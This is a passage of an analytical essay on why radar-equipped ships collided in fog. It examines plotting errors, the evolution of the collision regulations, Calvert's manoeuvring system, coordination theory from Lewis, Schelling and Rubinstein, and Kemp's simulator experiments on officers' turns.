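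This makes risk compensation believable, but the evidence for it is thin. Phillips relied on a rise in collisions in the English Channel area, from 60 to 94 between one eight-year period and the next, when radar might have been expected to reduce them. He called radar a likely cause, but did not think overconfidence had to be the only one. More ships would also have meant more collisions. The number of pairs of ships that can meet rises roughly with the square of the number of ships, so a quarter more traffic would be enough to produce that increase. Neither Phillips nor Saleh compares the speeds of ships with and without radar in the same fog, which would be a direct test.

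The *Andrea Doria* fits the pattern, since its captain, Calamai, slowed by little more than a knot in thick fog. *Learning from Experience Part III*, in the trade magazine WorkBoat, presents the collision as a prime example of human error, in which both ships' watches failed to act adequately as they approached head on at high speed. But we can't tell from this one case whether Calamai would have slowed more without radar.

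### Scanty information

The 1960 conference added an annex to the regulations with advice on radar, and Wylie chaired its working group. The annex warned against making assumptions from scanty information. The 1972 revision moved the annex's advice into the rules themselves.

Information can be scanty even when an officer has plotted two careful marks. Suppose another ship is coming the opposite way, eight miles off, and will pass half a mile to starboard. Both ships make 15 knots, so the gap closes by half a mile a minute. The officer reads the first bearing 2 degrees too far to starboard, which at eight miles puts his mark 0.28 miles out of place. He reads the second bearing correctly when the ship is six miles off.

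The marks are two miles apart, and he extends the line through them another six miles to his ship. The error at the first mark pivots the line about the second, so at his ship the error is three times as large, 0.84 miles, and in the opposite direction. His plot shows the other ship passing a third of a mile to port.

In general, if he marks the ship at ranges R₁ and R₂ and one bearing is wrong by an angle e, the plotted closest point of approach is wrong by about R₁ × R₂ × sin e ÷ (R₁ − R₂). The error shrinks as the marks get further apart:

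| Second mark at | Minutes since first mark | Minutes left | Plot shows the ship passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 miles | 2 | 14 | 1.4 miles to port |
| 6 miles | 4 | 12 | 0.34 miles to port |
| 5 miles | 6 | 10 | 0.04 miles to starboard |
| 4 miles | 8 | 8 | 0.22 miles to starboard |

An officer who believes the six-mile plot will probably turn to starboard to widen what he thinks is a port-to-port passing, which takes him towards the other ship's track. If he had waited until four miles, the plot would have given him the correct side, though not the correct distance. The table also supports a rule that the mathematician S. H. Hollingdale derived from the effects of such errors, that an officer should spend half the available time observing and half manoeuvring. Kemp thought this an important practical result. Two ships meeting from eight miles apart, each making 15 knots, have sixteen minutes,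 so the eight minutes of observing end when they are four miles apart.

Going slower gives an officer more time between ranges to take extra marks and notice if one does not fit. It does not make the plot any more accurate, since the formula contains only ranges and the angle. Bolton thought it sounder to stop when in doubt than "to steam along assuming knowledge one doesn't possess".

### Better mariners or better data

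Morrel (1962), in *Philosophy, Rules and the Collision Problem*, distinguished three rival remedies. The engineer E. S. Calvert wanted better rules, and Morrel wanted better data. Wylie had not named a remedy, but since he insisted that the rules were not to blame, Morrel suggested that he could be read as wanting better mariners.

The description fits part of Wylie's work. He compiled circulars for shipowners and their ships, then reworked them into *Legal Aspects of Radar and Collision*, an article that set extracts from court cases beside each point of the regulations. He also defended the rules by arguing that vast numbers of seamen learned them in youth and followed them all their lives without mishap. Morrel replied that the question was about the smaller number who did have mishaps. But Wylie also wanted better data, and in a later series he re-examined real collisions to see whether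 a fully automatic radar plotter on either ship would have prevented them.

Morrel's best argument against blaming the navigators was a reply to Calvert. Calvert had reasoned that mariners can see other ships, and so have good information, yet they still collide, so they must use that information badly. Morrel began with the same facts but assumed that mariners are competent, and concluded that their information must be inadequate. The collisions alone cannot show which of them is right. Morrel admitted that his faith in mariners was only a conviction, and proposed comparing what an officer needs to know for safety with what he can observe. He had made this comparison in earlier papers and concluded that officers could not observe everything they needed to know. The table above gives a small example, since the officer's only mistake of method is to trust his plot too early.

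The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in high-risk industries in *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984. He uses the term "noncollision course collisions" for cases in which ships that were about to pass safely turned and hit each other. He writes that when investigators looked carefully, the mariners turned out to have quite reasonable explanations for what they did. Small failures had combined to give them a false picture of the situation, and only afterwards could anyone say what they should have done. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course infers that when investigators blame operators for most accidents of some kind, the operators may well be facing an impossible task.

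Perrow's argument changes what can count as misuse in the harder cases, such as Carstens's two marks from a ship whose bow was swinging, though it does not excuse an officer who left the radar on the one-mile scale. The reviewer describes how a person makes a tentative guess, sees a few things that fit it, and forgets that it was tentative. Training can teach an officer to distrust his second mark but cannot make it accurate.

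### Two careful navigators

Two officers who are well trained, plot properly and turn in good time can still choose manoeuvres that cancel each other out. In Kemp's example, two ships are crossing at right angles and each officer decides to pass behind the other. Both turn at about the same moment, and the ships may be almost on a collision course again. *Calvert Methods of Manoeuvring to Avoid Collision at Sea* points out that an officer cannot rule out the other ship turning the opposite way. It may be turning for reasons unrelated to his ship, because ships in fog still have to get to their destinations.

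Someone who blamed the navigators would give the answer found in Wylie's letters. An officer who acts early has plenty of time to go on plotting, so he can see that something has gone wrong and correct it. A bold turn also shows up sooner on the other ship's radar. If the officer acts late, a foolish move by the other ship may be almost impossible to counter, and even slowing down may cause the collision.

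Officers who turn early have more room to notice that their turns have cancelled, and to stop. Suppose that two ships are closing at 40 knots, and that each officer turns and expects to pass a mile clear, but the turns cancel, so the bearing stays steady when it should drift. If each reading may be 2 degrees out, two readings may differ by 4 degrees through error alone, so an officer cannot be sure that something is wrong until the bearing should have drifted by at least 4 degrees. If the ships turned at eight miles, they are then about 5.2 miles apart, with nearly eight minutes left before they would collide. If they turned at four miles, they are about 3.2 miles apart, with less than five minutes left. If each ship needs a mile and a half to stop, as Wylie's did, and both officers start to stop their ships as soon as they notice, the ships that turned at eight miles end up about two miles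 apart, and those that turned at four miles only about 0.2 miles apart. If only one officer stops, the ships that turned at four miles collide before he has finished. At half the speed, the officers would have twice as long in either case.

So the reply holds better for two ships alone on the ocean than elsewhere. Morrel warned that when several ships are nearby, earlier and larger turns make officers turn more often, and that the combination "can mean chaos". An early turn also relies on a long-range plot, the kind most likely to be wrong. The correction can then clash just as the first turn did, because both officers may notice the trouble and act on it at the same time.

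The *Crystal Jewel* and the *British Aviator* met most of the conditions in the reply, since both were at half speed and their officers had half an hour's warning. The appeal judges were probably right to blame misuse of radar, but the officers had enough time for a series of manoeuvres, and each change of course by one ship put the other's plot out of date.

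## The view that rules written for sight no longer fitted

Neither master in that collision had a rule for which way to turn in fog. Some writers concluded that better officers would not have been enough, because the steering rules relied on what an officer could see by eye but not on a radar screen.

### What a give-way rule needs

Two ships on a collision course usually have to do different things. If one is going to pass behind the other, the other must not try to do the same. So a rule has to give the ships different roles, and both officers have to reach the same conclusion about which ship has which role without speaking to each other. Kemp calls whatever they use for this a frame of reference, meaning a set of directions or markings in which each party can place itself and the other.

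Drivers use the road to settle who gives way. Sailing crews used the wind, which comes from the same compass direction for both ships. The ship with the wind on its port side gave way to the one with the wind on its starboard side. In the Royal Navy, junior captains once gave way to senior ones, which worked within a fleet but could not work between strangers.

For ships under engine power, the roles depend on where the bows point. In a crossing, the two officers' views are consistent, because one has the other ship to starboard and the other has it to port. But an officer needs the other ship's heading to know whether he is crossing, meeting or overtaking it. The difficulty is clearest in overtaking, where the angle that decides the roles is measured from the bow of the ship in front. The officer on that ship can measure it directly, but his duty is only to carry on. The officer coming up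 behind has to keep clear, and he must judge which way the other ship is pointing.

An officer using radar can get the other ship's course only from a plot, and small errors in the plot can cause large errors in the course. In the earlier example of marks at eight and six miles, the 2-degree error in the first mark also puts the other ship's course out by about 16 degrees, so a ship on an exactly opposite course appears to be crossing. The other officer may make a different error, or have no radar. The two officers may then take on conflicting duties, even if both know the rules perfectly.

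Before radar, an officer in fog could not steer around a ship he had not detected. The fog rules therefore only slowed ships down, and it hardly mattered that they did not assign roles, such as which ship should give way. Radar let officers manoeuvre while their ships were miles apart, but they still had no agreed way to choose those roles.

### How the regulations changed

The governments that met in 1948 had little experience of merchant ships using radar. They recommended only that a master with a radio aid remember that it did not relieve him of any of his duties, in particular those on fog signals and moderate speed. The British delegates wanted as few changes as possible, since seamen regarded the rules as gospel.

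In 1960 the conference defined "in sight" to mean that one ship could see the other by eye, which excluded radar contact. It also added a paragraph to the fog rule. An officer who detected a ship forward of his beam before seeing or hearing it could now take "early and substantial action" to avoid getting close. If he could not avoid it, he had to stop his engines in time to avoid a collision and then proceed carefully. The U.S. Coast Guard (1964) judged the new rules on conduct in fog the most significant part of the revision.

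But the paragraph did not cover which way to turn. The annex on radar contained only a hesitant remark that a turn to starboard was generally preferable, particularly for ships on nearly opposite courses. The Soviet delegation had proposed a convention that ships manoeuvring at long range would do so in a way that made the bearing from one to the other decrease, but the conference rejected it. Two officers could therefore both take early and substantial action, only for their turns to cancel out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, seamen had made long-range turns for decades with great success, but when both ships turned, they sometimes made a series of cancelling manoeuvres and collided.

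The 1972 COLREGs, which took effect in 1977, went further in three rules:

- Rule 7 covers judging the risk. Officers must use all available means, including systematic radar plotting, and the rule repeats the annex's warning about scanty information. If they are in doubt, they must assume that there is a risk.
- Rule 8 covers avoiding action. As Rowell (2020), in *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, quotes it, a change of course or speed should be large enough to be "readily apparent" to an officer watching by eye or radar. Officers should avoid a series of small changes, and Calamai's turn of 4 degrees would have been a poor start.
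- Rule 19 covers ships out of sight of one another in or near fog. An officer who detects another ship by radar alone must work out whether the two are going to come too close, and if so he must act in ample time. As far as possible, he must not turn to port for a ship forward of his beam, unless he is overtaking it, or turn towards a ship that is abeam or behind the beam. If he cannot avoid getting close to a ship forward of the beam, he must slow down until his ship can only just steer, and stop if necessary.

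What had been a permission in 1960 became a duty, and it falls on both ships.

### Calvert's single rule

Gauw, a Dutch rear admiral, had proposed in 1955 that both ships should act, in fog or in clear weather. The ship with the other to starboard would pass behind it, and the ship with the other to port would pass ahead. If only one officer knew about the encounter, he could still resolve it alone. But each officer had to know the other ship's heading, which radar could not show well. Sadler (1957), who ran Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, then gave a connected account of the mathematics of relative motion but drew no conclusions about what seamen should do.

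In 1960 Calvert, who had worked on aircraft collisions at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, proposed a system that needed only the other ship's bearing. He used the line of sight between the two ships, which, as in the steady-bearing test, does not turn if they are going to collide. To pass clear, the ships must make the line turn either clockwise or anticlockwise, and both officers see it turn in the same direction. Calvert proposed that each officer manoeuvre so that his own action, if the other ship did nothing, would turn the line anticlockwise as seen from above. He chose that direction because the existing rules already produced it when ships met end on and passed port-to-port, or when one ship turned to starboard to pass behind another.

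An officer can work out what to do from the bearing alone. He turns to starboard for a ship forward of the beam and to port for one behind it. Slowing down helps if the other ship is to starboard, and speeding up helps if it is to port. Clissold, in *Calvert's Manoeuvres and the Collision Regulations* (1969), drafted this as a rule, with a table of turns. The turn is 30 degrees to starboard for a ship dead ahead, falling to 10 degrees for one 80 degrees to port and rising to 50 degrees for one 80 degrees to starboard. If both ships follow the table, they pass at half the distance that separated them when they turned.

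Calvert later published a formula for how fast a turn builds up the passing distance, and Kemp extended it to changes of speed. Let V be the ship's speed, α its turn to starboard, and φ the direction of the other ship, measured clockwise from one's own port beam, so that a ship dead ahead is at 90 degrees. For ships on a collision course, the turn adds distance at this rate:

V × 2 sin(α/2) × sin(φ − α/2)

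A positive result means that the turn rotates the line of sight anticlockwise, and a negative result means clockwise. If the other ship is dead ahead, a ship that makes 20 knots and turns 28 degrees adds distance at 9.4 knots, or about 0.16 miles a minute. The other ship also contributes, and the two contributions cannot cancel if both are positive.

Hollingdale, a mathematician and colleague of Calvert's, showed in 1961 that this is the only consistent system in which an officer's manoeuvre depends only on the bearing of the other ship. Both officers use the same rule, but each sees the other on a different bearing. If the rule rotated the line clockwise for some bearings and anticlockwise for others, then in some encounters one officer would rotate it clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and their manoeuvres would work against each other. So every manoeuvre has to rotate the line the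 same way. Strictly, this leaves two systems that mirror each other, like driving on the left or the right. In *Manoeuvres to Ensure the Avoidance of Collision*, his 1961 reply to critics, Calvert argued that officers had in effect only these two choices, and that the one practical problem was to make sure both chose the same one.

The system does well on the earlier encounter between two 20-knot ships, in which one turned 5 degrees to port, the other turned 28 degrees to starboard, and the turns cancelled each other. If both ships instead turn 28 degrees to starboard, the line of relative motion swings 28 degrees, from 11.3 degrees on one side of the line of sight to 16.7 degrees on the other. The ships then pass port-to-port about 1.5 miles apart.

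Clissold's table also deals with Kemp's example of two ships that cross at right angles and both try to pass behind. Suppose they have equal speeds and are five miles apart on a collision course. The officer who sees the other ship 45 degrees to starboard turns about 39 degrees to starboard, which takes him behind it. The officer who sees the other ship 45 degrees to port turns about 21 degrees to starboard, which widens the gap. The ships pass two and a half miles apart.

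### Wylie's objections

Wylie doubted that the system would work "even on a planet composed solely of deep water" with mathematicians in charge of every ship. He thought the real difference was between a system that makes someone responsible for keeping clear and one that prescribes the manoeuvre. An officer with that responsibility can choose an action to suit the whole scene. A rule that prescribes the action must also prescribe when to begin it, and "when there is risk of collision" covers too long and vague a period for that.

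Wylie also pointed out that an officer at sea seldom has only one other ship to consider. If one ship is approaching from ahead and a faster one from directly behind, Calvert's system requires a turn to starboard for the first and a turn to port for the second. Kemp replied that Wylie could have made the same criticism of the rules he was defending. Under those rules, an officer might have to give way to a ship on his starboard side while holding his course for one on his port side. Wylie's point still holds in crowded water, where freedom to choose the manoeuvre matters most, and Calvert accepted that he had not yet adapted his system to channels.

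Kemp gave the same reply to Wylie's objection about ships that turn for other reasons. An officer may turn towards his destination, turn to avoid a third ship, or slow down because he is entering fog, and another officer may mistake any of these for a response to him. Slowing down is a particular problem for Calvert's system. It is the most natural precaution in fog, but if the other ship is to port, it rotates the line of sight clockwise, as the Soviet government objected in 1970. In an example Calvert had given himself, one ship turned 45 degrees to starboard and the other halved its speed. When the first ship returned to its old course, the two were heading for a collision. Calvert answered that a radar display he had designed would show what had happened to the officer, who could then stay on the new course for longer. But in 1971 he was still arguing for ships to adopt such a display.

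Another difficulty is that some ships cannot speed up. If another ship is on a collision course directly off the port beam, φ is zero and the formula gives −2V sin²(α/2), which is negative for every turn, so only speeding up helps. In *Calvert Methods of Manoeuvring to Avoid Collision at Sea*, Wylie warned that speeding up could be unnerving when several ships were nearby, and that big tankers and cargo ships took a long time to gain speed. Kemp added that many ships had no speed in reserve.

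This is less serious than it sounds. A ship that stays directly abeam of another while closing on it must be the faster one, and it sees the slower ship forward of its own beam, where a turn to starboard works well. The slower ship is in danger only if the faster one does nothing, perhaps because it has no radar. In *Collision Avoidance by Manoeuvre* (1971), Calvert wanted officers to treat this as an emergency with its own tactics. A working party of Britain's Institute of Navigation drew up a diagram in which the slower ship turned away to starboard, and Calvert refused to support the working party's recommendations.

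Captain Wynne-Edwards, a naval officer who sided with Wylie, defended the old rules because they made ships predictable. He argued that when only one ship has to act, its officer can forecast exactly what the other will do. This is a good reason to keep the steering rules for ships in sight, but it doesn't count against a convention for fog, because in fog neither ship had a duty to hold its course.

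### The return of the port-helm rule

Seamen had tried one rule for everybody before. When two steamships met, the Trinity House rule of 1840 had both turn to starboard. People called it the port-helm rule because pushing the tiller to port turned the ship to starboard. Parliament made the starboard turn law in 1851. The courts blamed any ship that had not made the turn, so officers turned to starboard in almost every encounter to be in the right if they collided. When the 1863 rules replaced that law, the Board of Trade printed the slogan "The reckless use of port helm leads to collision" on the cover.

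Two ships could both obey the port-helm rule and still collide, a fault that Calvert's system fixes. The formula shows why the rule failed. If the other ship is 80 degrees to port, φ is 10 degrees, and a turn to starboard helps only if it is smaller than 20 degrees. A larger turn makes the ships pass closer together. The port-helm rule had no such limit, and it also sent a ship to starboard for a threat from behind the beam, when the ship should turn to port.

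But it does not fix the problem Captain Drew described in 1860, in which two ships would have passed safely but collide because one of them turns. The two 20-knot ships were going to pass a mile apart starboard-to-starboard, with the line of sight rotating clockwise. To pass port-to-port instead, they must first go through a collision course. If each turns only 11.3 degrees to starboard, they collide. If each turns 28 degrees but goes back to its old course after a little over three minutes, they are heading straight for each other, about three miles apart. Calvert himself insisted that an encounter is not over until both ships are back on their original course and speed.

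Calvert knew that about half of all encounters would start with the line between the ships rotating clockwise, and thought there might be no complete solution. One difficulty is that an officer cannot identify these encounters at long range. In Calvert's example, an officer who cannot notice a bearing change of less than 3 degrees per mile of approach could, at ten miles, mistake a ship that would pass five miles clear for one on a collision course. The error shrinks with the square of the range, so at five miles it is about 1.3 miles. Calvert therefore advised officers to wait, then make a large turn at short range and hold it briefly. This suits small, manoeuvrable vessels better than ships that need a mile and a half to stop.

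His other remedy was for the officers to agree by signal that both would turn to port, reversing the convention. In 1948 the American delegation had proposed that ships should arrange a starboard-to-starboard passing by whistle, but the conference rejected this. Gauw, whose own rules also rotated the line anticlockwise, opposed any reversal because he had seen too many collisions in which one ship kept sounding two blasts, the other kept answering with one, and neither gave way.

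Calvert thought the *Andrea Doria* sank because its master turned to port without any such agreement. He believed the Italian ship's radar had put the *Stockholm* on the wrong side, but the later reconstruction suggests the mistake was made on the Swedish ship. His point about procedure does not depend on who was mistaken, since the two officers were making room on opposite sides. If both had turned 28 degrees to starboard when four miles apart, the ships would have passed with more than a mile and a half between them. The rule works well for ships that would otherwise pass very close, but it adds danger when they would have passed a mile apart, unless both officers turn far enough or both hold course.

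### What Rule 19 kept

Rule 19 does not mention the line of sight, but much of it matches Calvert's system:

| Where the other ship lies | Calvert's manoeuvre | What Rule 19 tells officers to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead or on either bow | Turn to starboard | Turning to port, unless overtaking |
| Starboard beam | Slow down, or turn either way | Turning to starboard |
| Behind the beam, to starboard | Turn to port | Turning to starboard |
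| Behind the beam, to port | Turn to port | Turning to port |
| Port beam | Speed up | Turning to port |

Both ships have to act, and apart from the exception for overtaking, an officer can choose his turn from the other ship's bearing alone. The two systems conflict when the other ship is behind the beam to port, because Rule 19 forbids the turn Calvert wanted. If the other ship is on the port beam, the rule allows only a turn away to starboard, which rotates the line of sight clockwise, as in the working party's diagram. Rule 19 also requires a ship to slow down when it cannot avoid getting close to another, even if the other ship is on its port bow.

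The text does not show how much of this came from Calvert. Like Rule 19, Clissold's 1969 draft would have banned turns to port for a ship detected ahead of the beam. But Soviet researchers had reached similar conclusions in 1958, and the custom of passing port-to-port is far older. Kemp reports that some people saw a related change for ships in sight as a conscious step towards Calvert's system. He called it "a very small and hesitant step".

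The difference on the port side still allows two ships' manoeuvres to cancel each other out. Suppose a ship is steering north at 10 knots, and a 20-knot ship four miles to the west is on a collision course with it. The faster ship sees the slower one 30 degrees to starboard and turns 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind it, so it is now steering east. That turn alone would make the ships pass 1.8 miles apart. The slower ship turns 90 degrees away, which alone would make them pass 3.2 miles apart, and also ends up steering east. Rule 19 permits both turns, but together they put the faster ship directly behind the slower one and heading straight for it. The ships are now closing at 10 knots instead of 17, which gives the officers 24 minutes to notice instead of 14.

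## The view that each ship mispredicted the other

The two ships in that last example are in danger again because each officer planned his turn on a wrong prediction of what the other ship would do. Phillips saw collisions in general in much the same way. He called a collision "essentially a social encounter" and wrote that, although it is the ships that collide, the cause lies in "the decisions and indecisions of the two human agents" who control them.

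Spelled out, the idea becomes an argument with four steps:

- A convention keeps ships apart only if each officer can forecast what the other will do.
- Sight gave both officers a shared perception of the encounter.
- By radar, each officer had a private picture. He could not tell what picture the other officer had, or whether he had one at all.
- So each officer forecast the other ship's movements from a picture that the other officer did not share, and both forecasts could be wrong at once.

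The result is mutual misprediction, in which each party acts on a wrong forecast of the other and their actions clash. If the argument is right, better plotting would not be enough, because no plot shows what the other officer is about to do. A better rule would not be enough either. Calvert's system needed only the other ship's bearing, but in thick fog an officer needed radar to get even that, and he could not count on the other ship to follow any system if nobody aboard knew he was there.

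### The ship that will not react

Taussig's advice to assume that the other ship had no radar keeps an officer from relying on that ship to keep clear, but it can make two officers with radar mispredict each other if both follow it. A ship without radar does not know that anyone is near until it hears a fog signal, so until then it will probably hold its course and speed. Each officer therefore expects the other ship to continue in a straight line and plans his own turn to clear it, and both predictions are wrong once both officers act.

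How bad the advice was depended on how many ships had radar. The assumption that the other ship was not using radar would be wrong one time in ten if one ship in ten used it, and nine times in ten if nine in ten did. It is hard to say how many merchant ships had radar in the early 1950s, because Kemp and colleagues, unlike the U.S. Coast Guard, recall that few had it in the middle years of the century. An officer in fog knew even less about whether the ship ahead of him had it.

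Taussig saw part of the difficulty. He also told officers in coastal waters to allow for the other ship changing course or speed, and to remember that ships nearby might have radar. He concluded that they needed good judgement more than a set doctrine. But assuming that the other ship has radar is no safer than assuming it doesn't. An officer who does so may wait for the other ship to move out of the way, and if both officers wait, neither ship will.

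### What a convention needs

The philosopher David Lewis studied situations like this in his book *Convention* (1969). He called them coordination problems, in which people want the same outcome but can reach it only if their choices fit together. People often solve them by convention. Not everything that everybody does is a convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives eating and sleeping as examples. On Lewis's account, a convention must also have an alternative that people could have settled on, and people must keep to it because of what they prefer and what they expect of each other. *David Lewis On Convention* disputes that this account captures the ordinary idea. Passing port-to-port fits Lewis's description well, since passing starboard-to-starboard would have worked equally well if everyone had adopted it.

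Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but now they all know that the others know.

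A whistle signal between ships in sight of each other also made a turn common knowledge. The other officer might already have seen the ship begin to turn, but after one short blast each officer knew that the other knew about it. Officers relying on radar often lacked even the first step toward common knowledge, because one of them might not know that there was an encounter.

On Lewis's account, two officers could know the regulations by heart and still be unable to use them, because they had common knowledge of the rule but not of the situation that called for it. But seamen don't seem to have needed common knowledge of the situation. Officers had been turning to starboard for echoes at long range for years, mostly with success, and none of them can have had it.

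Schelling (1980), an economist, gives a looser account in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked what people do when they must make the same choice without talking, like a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. They look for what he called a focal point, an answer so obvious that each expects the other to expect it. The answer should be unique as well as prominent. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

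When two ships are going to pass starboard-to-starboard a mile apart, each officer has two obvious choices, to make the customary turn to starboard or to hold course. Schelling found that the existing state of affairs, like custom, is a strong focal point. He gave one player a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each secretly chose whether to change his own sheet, and they were paid only if exactly one X remained. Eighteen of 22 players with the X kept it, and 14 of 19 with the blank sheet left it blank. At sea, if one officer follows custom and turns while the other holds course, each does something sensible, but their actions clash.

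Another of Schelling's tests counts against the idea that the trouble was officers seeing different things. He told only one of two players where the other was, and both knew who had been told. Almost all the informed players walked the whole way, while most of the uninformed ones stayed put. The unequal information settled who should move. Likewise, if two officers had known that only one of their ships had radar, the one with radar could have done all the avoiding. Radar made the officers hard to predict because neither knew what the other knew.

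### Could messages have helped?

If officers lacked common knowledge, they might have tried to create it by signalling. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed why this is harder than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose action A or action B.

There is a 0.51 chance that both players should choose A and a 0.49 chance that both should choose B. Each gets 2 if they both make the right choice. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4, and a player who chooses A never loses anything. Only Lizzi learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of going missing, say 1 in 100, and the exchange ends when one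 does. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

1. If the situation calls for A, Lizzi sends nothing and chooses A.
2. Suppose Joanna has received nothing. Either the situation calls for A, which has probability 0.51, or it calls for B and the first message went missing, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049. The first is about a hundred times as likely, so she chooses A.
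3. Suppose Lizzi has sent one message and has had no confirmation. Either her message went missing (probability 0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). So the chance that Joanna received nothing is slightly more than half, about 50.25 per cent, and in that case Joanna chooses A. If Lizzi chooses B, she can expect at best 0.5025 × −4 + 0.4975 × 2, which is about −1. Choosing A gives her 0, so she chooses A.
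4. Suppose Joanna has received the message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing more. Her confirmation is slightly more likely to have gone missing than Lizzi's reply to it. If it did, Lizzi is in the position of step 3 and chooses A, so Joanna chooses A too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Even if the players have exchanged a hundred confirmations and both know that the situation calls for B, the only equilibrium is for both to choose A.

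Calvert proposed that two officers might agree by signal to reverse the usual convention and both turn to port. But an officer who sounds his whistle in fog and hears no reply cannot tell whether the other ship missed his signal or he missed its answer. If he turns to port and the other officer turns to starboard, the ships may collide. In clear weather he could see the other ship turn, so he would not have this doubt.

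But the game is a poor model of the radar-assisted collisions. Rubinstein's players never clash, because they settle for the safe outcome and miss the better one, whereas officers at sea took actions that clashed, usually without exchanging any messages. In practice, people also do not follow such inductions to the end, and Strzalecki, who studies how deeply people reason about each other, cites the game as a classic illustration of this.

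Theorists disagree about how much the result depends on its set-up. *Faulty Communication* found that it survives more realistic timing of the messages and more than two players. But *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) let players decide whether to pay for each message, and found an equilibrium in which one message is enough. *A note on the E-mail game* (Dulleck, 1997) limited the information one player could use, and in the best equilibrium the players did act on the number of messages. So an officer had good reason to signal, as long as he did not treat one unanswered signal as an agreement.

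### How often two officers would disagree

The argument also depends on misjudgements being common enough to matter. Suppose that two ships are going to pass on a definite side, and that each officer independently has a probability e of getting the side wrong. They disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, and since it could be either officer, the probability of this is 2e(1 − e). If each is wrong one time in ten, they disagree 18 per cent of the time, and if each is wrong three times in ten, 42 per cent.

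When two officers disagree about which side their ships will pass on, they make room on opposite sides and their manoeuvres cancel out. If both are wrong about the side, they at least turn the same way, and the ships still pass clear if the turns are large enough.

For officers who rely on two radar marks, e depends on how long they wait. Suppose two ships on opposite courses will pass half a mile apart, starboard-to-starboard, and both officers make a first mark at eight miles. Suppose also that each bearing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so about two readings in three are within a degree of the truth.

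| Second mark at | Chance that one officer gets the side wrong | Chance that the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 miles | 36% | 46% |
| 6 miles | 20% | 32% |
| 5 miles | 6% | 12% |
| 4 miles | 0.6% | 1% |

At long range, two careful officers would disagree almost half the time. Waiting nearly removes the problem, which supports those who blamed the collisions on misuse of radar. The calculation assumes that the officers' errors are independent. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the chance of disagreement falls to 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ), where e is each officer's chance of error. If their errors always matched, the officers would never disagree, even when both were wrong.

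Most disagreements between ships cannot have ended in collisions. Kemp calculated that ships in the Dover Strait would collide 5,063 times a year if they moved at random, like molecules in a gas, and took no avoiding action. He assumed 24 ships in 400 square miles, travelling at an average of 12.5 knots. The actual number of collisions was about four a year. He noted that pedestrians crossing a railway concourse do about as well without any formal rules. They must misjudge each other constantly, but they see the mistake at once and can correct it in a step, whereas officers on large ships in fog saw it late and corrected it slowly.

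### Kemp's experiments

Writers had relied mainly on their own experience when they argued about what officers would do in an encounter. Kemp studied the question experimentally for his thesis, using the radar simulator at the City of London Polytechnic. Each subject sat alone at a radar screen and controlled the course and speed of a simulated 10,000-ton ship, while Kemp controlled the other ships.

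In the main series, the subject's ship and one other were on opposite courses, ten miles apart, each making 10 knots. In one encounter they were exactly end on, and in the other four they would have passed starboard-to-starboard at half a mile, one mile, a mile and a half or two miles. The other ship always held its course and speed. Six experienced officers and six cadets with a year or two at sea, all of whom knew the regulations, tried all five encounters.

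Kemp then imagined each of the twelve subjects meeting every other, which gives 66 pairs. He counted a clash whenever one member of a pair had turned to port and the other to starboard.

| Ships would pass at | Turned to starboard | Turned to port | Held course | Clashing pairs out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (end on) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 miles | 10 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 mile | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
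| 1.5 miles | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 miles | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

At one mile, 55 per cent of the pairs would have clashed. This figure comes from the disagreement formula, with the share of port turns in place of e. An even split gives 50 per cent, and the figure is a little higher because nobody can be paired with himself. Kemp thought his counts were, if anything, too low, since a ship that holds its course can also collide with one that turns too little to starboard. He concluded that officers were unpredictable when the other ship would pass between about a quarter of a mile and a mile and three quarters to starboard. From ten miles away, such a ship lies between 1½ and 10 degrees off the starboard bow, which he called the sector of uncertainty. The sector matters because, in a 1969 American study he cites, all 96 open-water collisions had begun with the ships end on or nearly so.

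Kemp also tested people who had never been to sea, mostly city clerical workers and Polytechnic staff. They did not know the regulations, but he let them practise first. Thirteen of them gave results for the end-on encounter. Eight turned to starboard and five to port, which is consistent with chance. In the one-mile encounter, all seven who gave a result either turned to port, away from the other ship, or held their course, so none of their actions would have clashed. Knowing the rules had prevented clashes in the end-on encounter but caused them in the one-mile encounter. For encounters of this second kind, Kemp thought the regulations "worse than no rules at all". He was drawn to a rule that a parliamentary committee had recommended in 1831, under which steamships that were not directly end on would only turn away from each other.

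Only seven novices gave a result in that encounter and eight others gave none, but the trained subjects' even split is still hard to dismiss. It suggests that two officers can clash even when they have the same information. Kemp's subjects all saw the same situation on the same kind of screen and had learned the same rules, but they differed over whether the rules' preference for starboard applied when the ships were already going to pass clear. Schelling's work would lead one to expect this choice between two focal points.

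### A ship on the port side

Kemp next put the two ships on crossing courses at right angles. Each was travelling at 10 knots and was 5.5 miles from the point where they would collide. When the other ship came from starboard, 23 of 24 experienced officers turned to starboard to pass behind it, and one slowed down. Of 14 novices, nine also turned to starboard, four sped up to pass ahead, and one slowed down.

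When the other ship came from port, all 15 novices did what Kemp called the natural thing, which resolved the encounter quickly at the price of closing faster at first. Ten turned to port to pass behind the other ship. Five sped up to pass ahead, two of whom also turned to starboard. The 23 experienced officers split 11 to 12 between natural and unnatural actions:

- Nine turned to port.
- Seven turned to starboard, away from the other ship, and let it pass ahead.
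- Five only slowed down.
- Two sped up and passed ahead.

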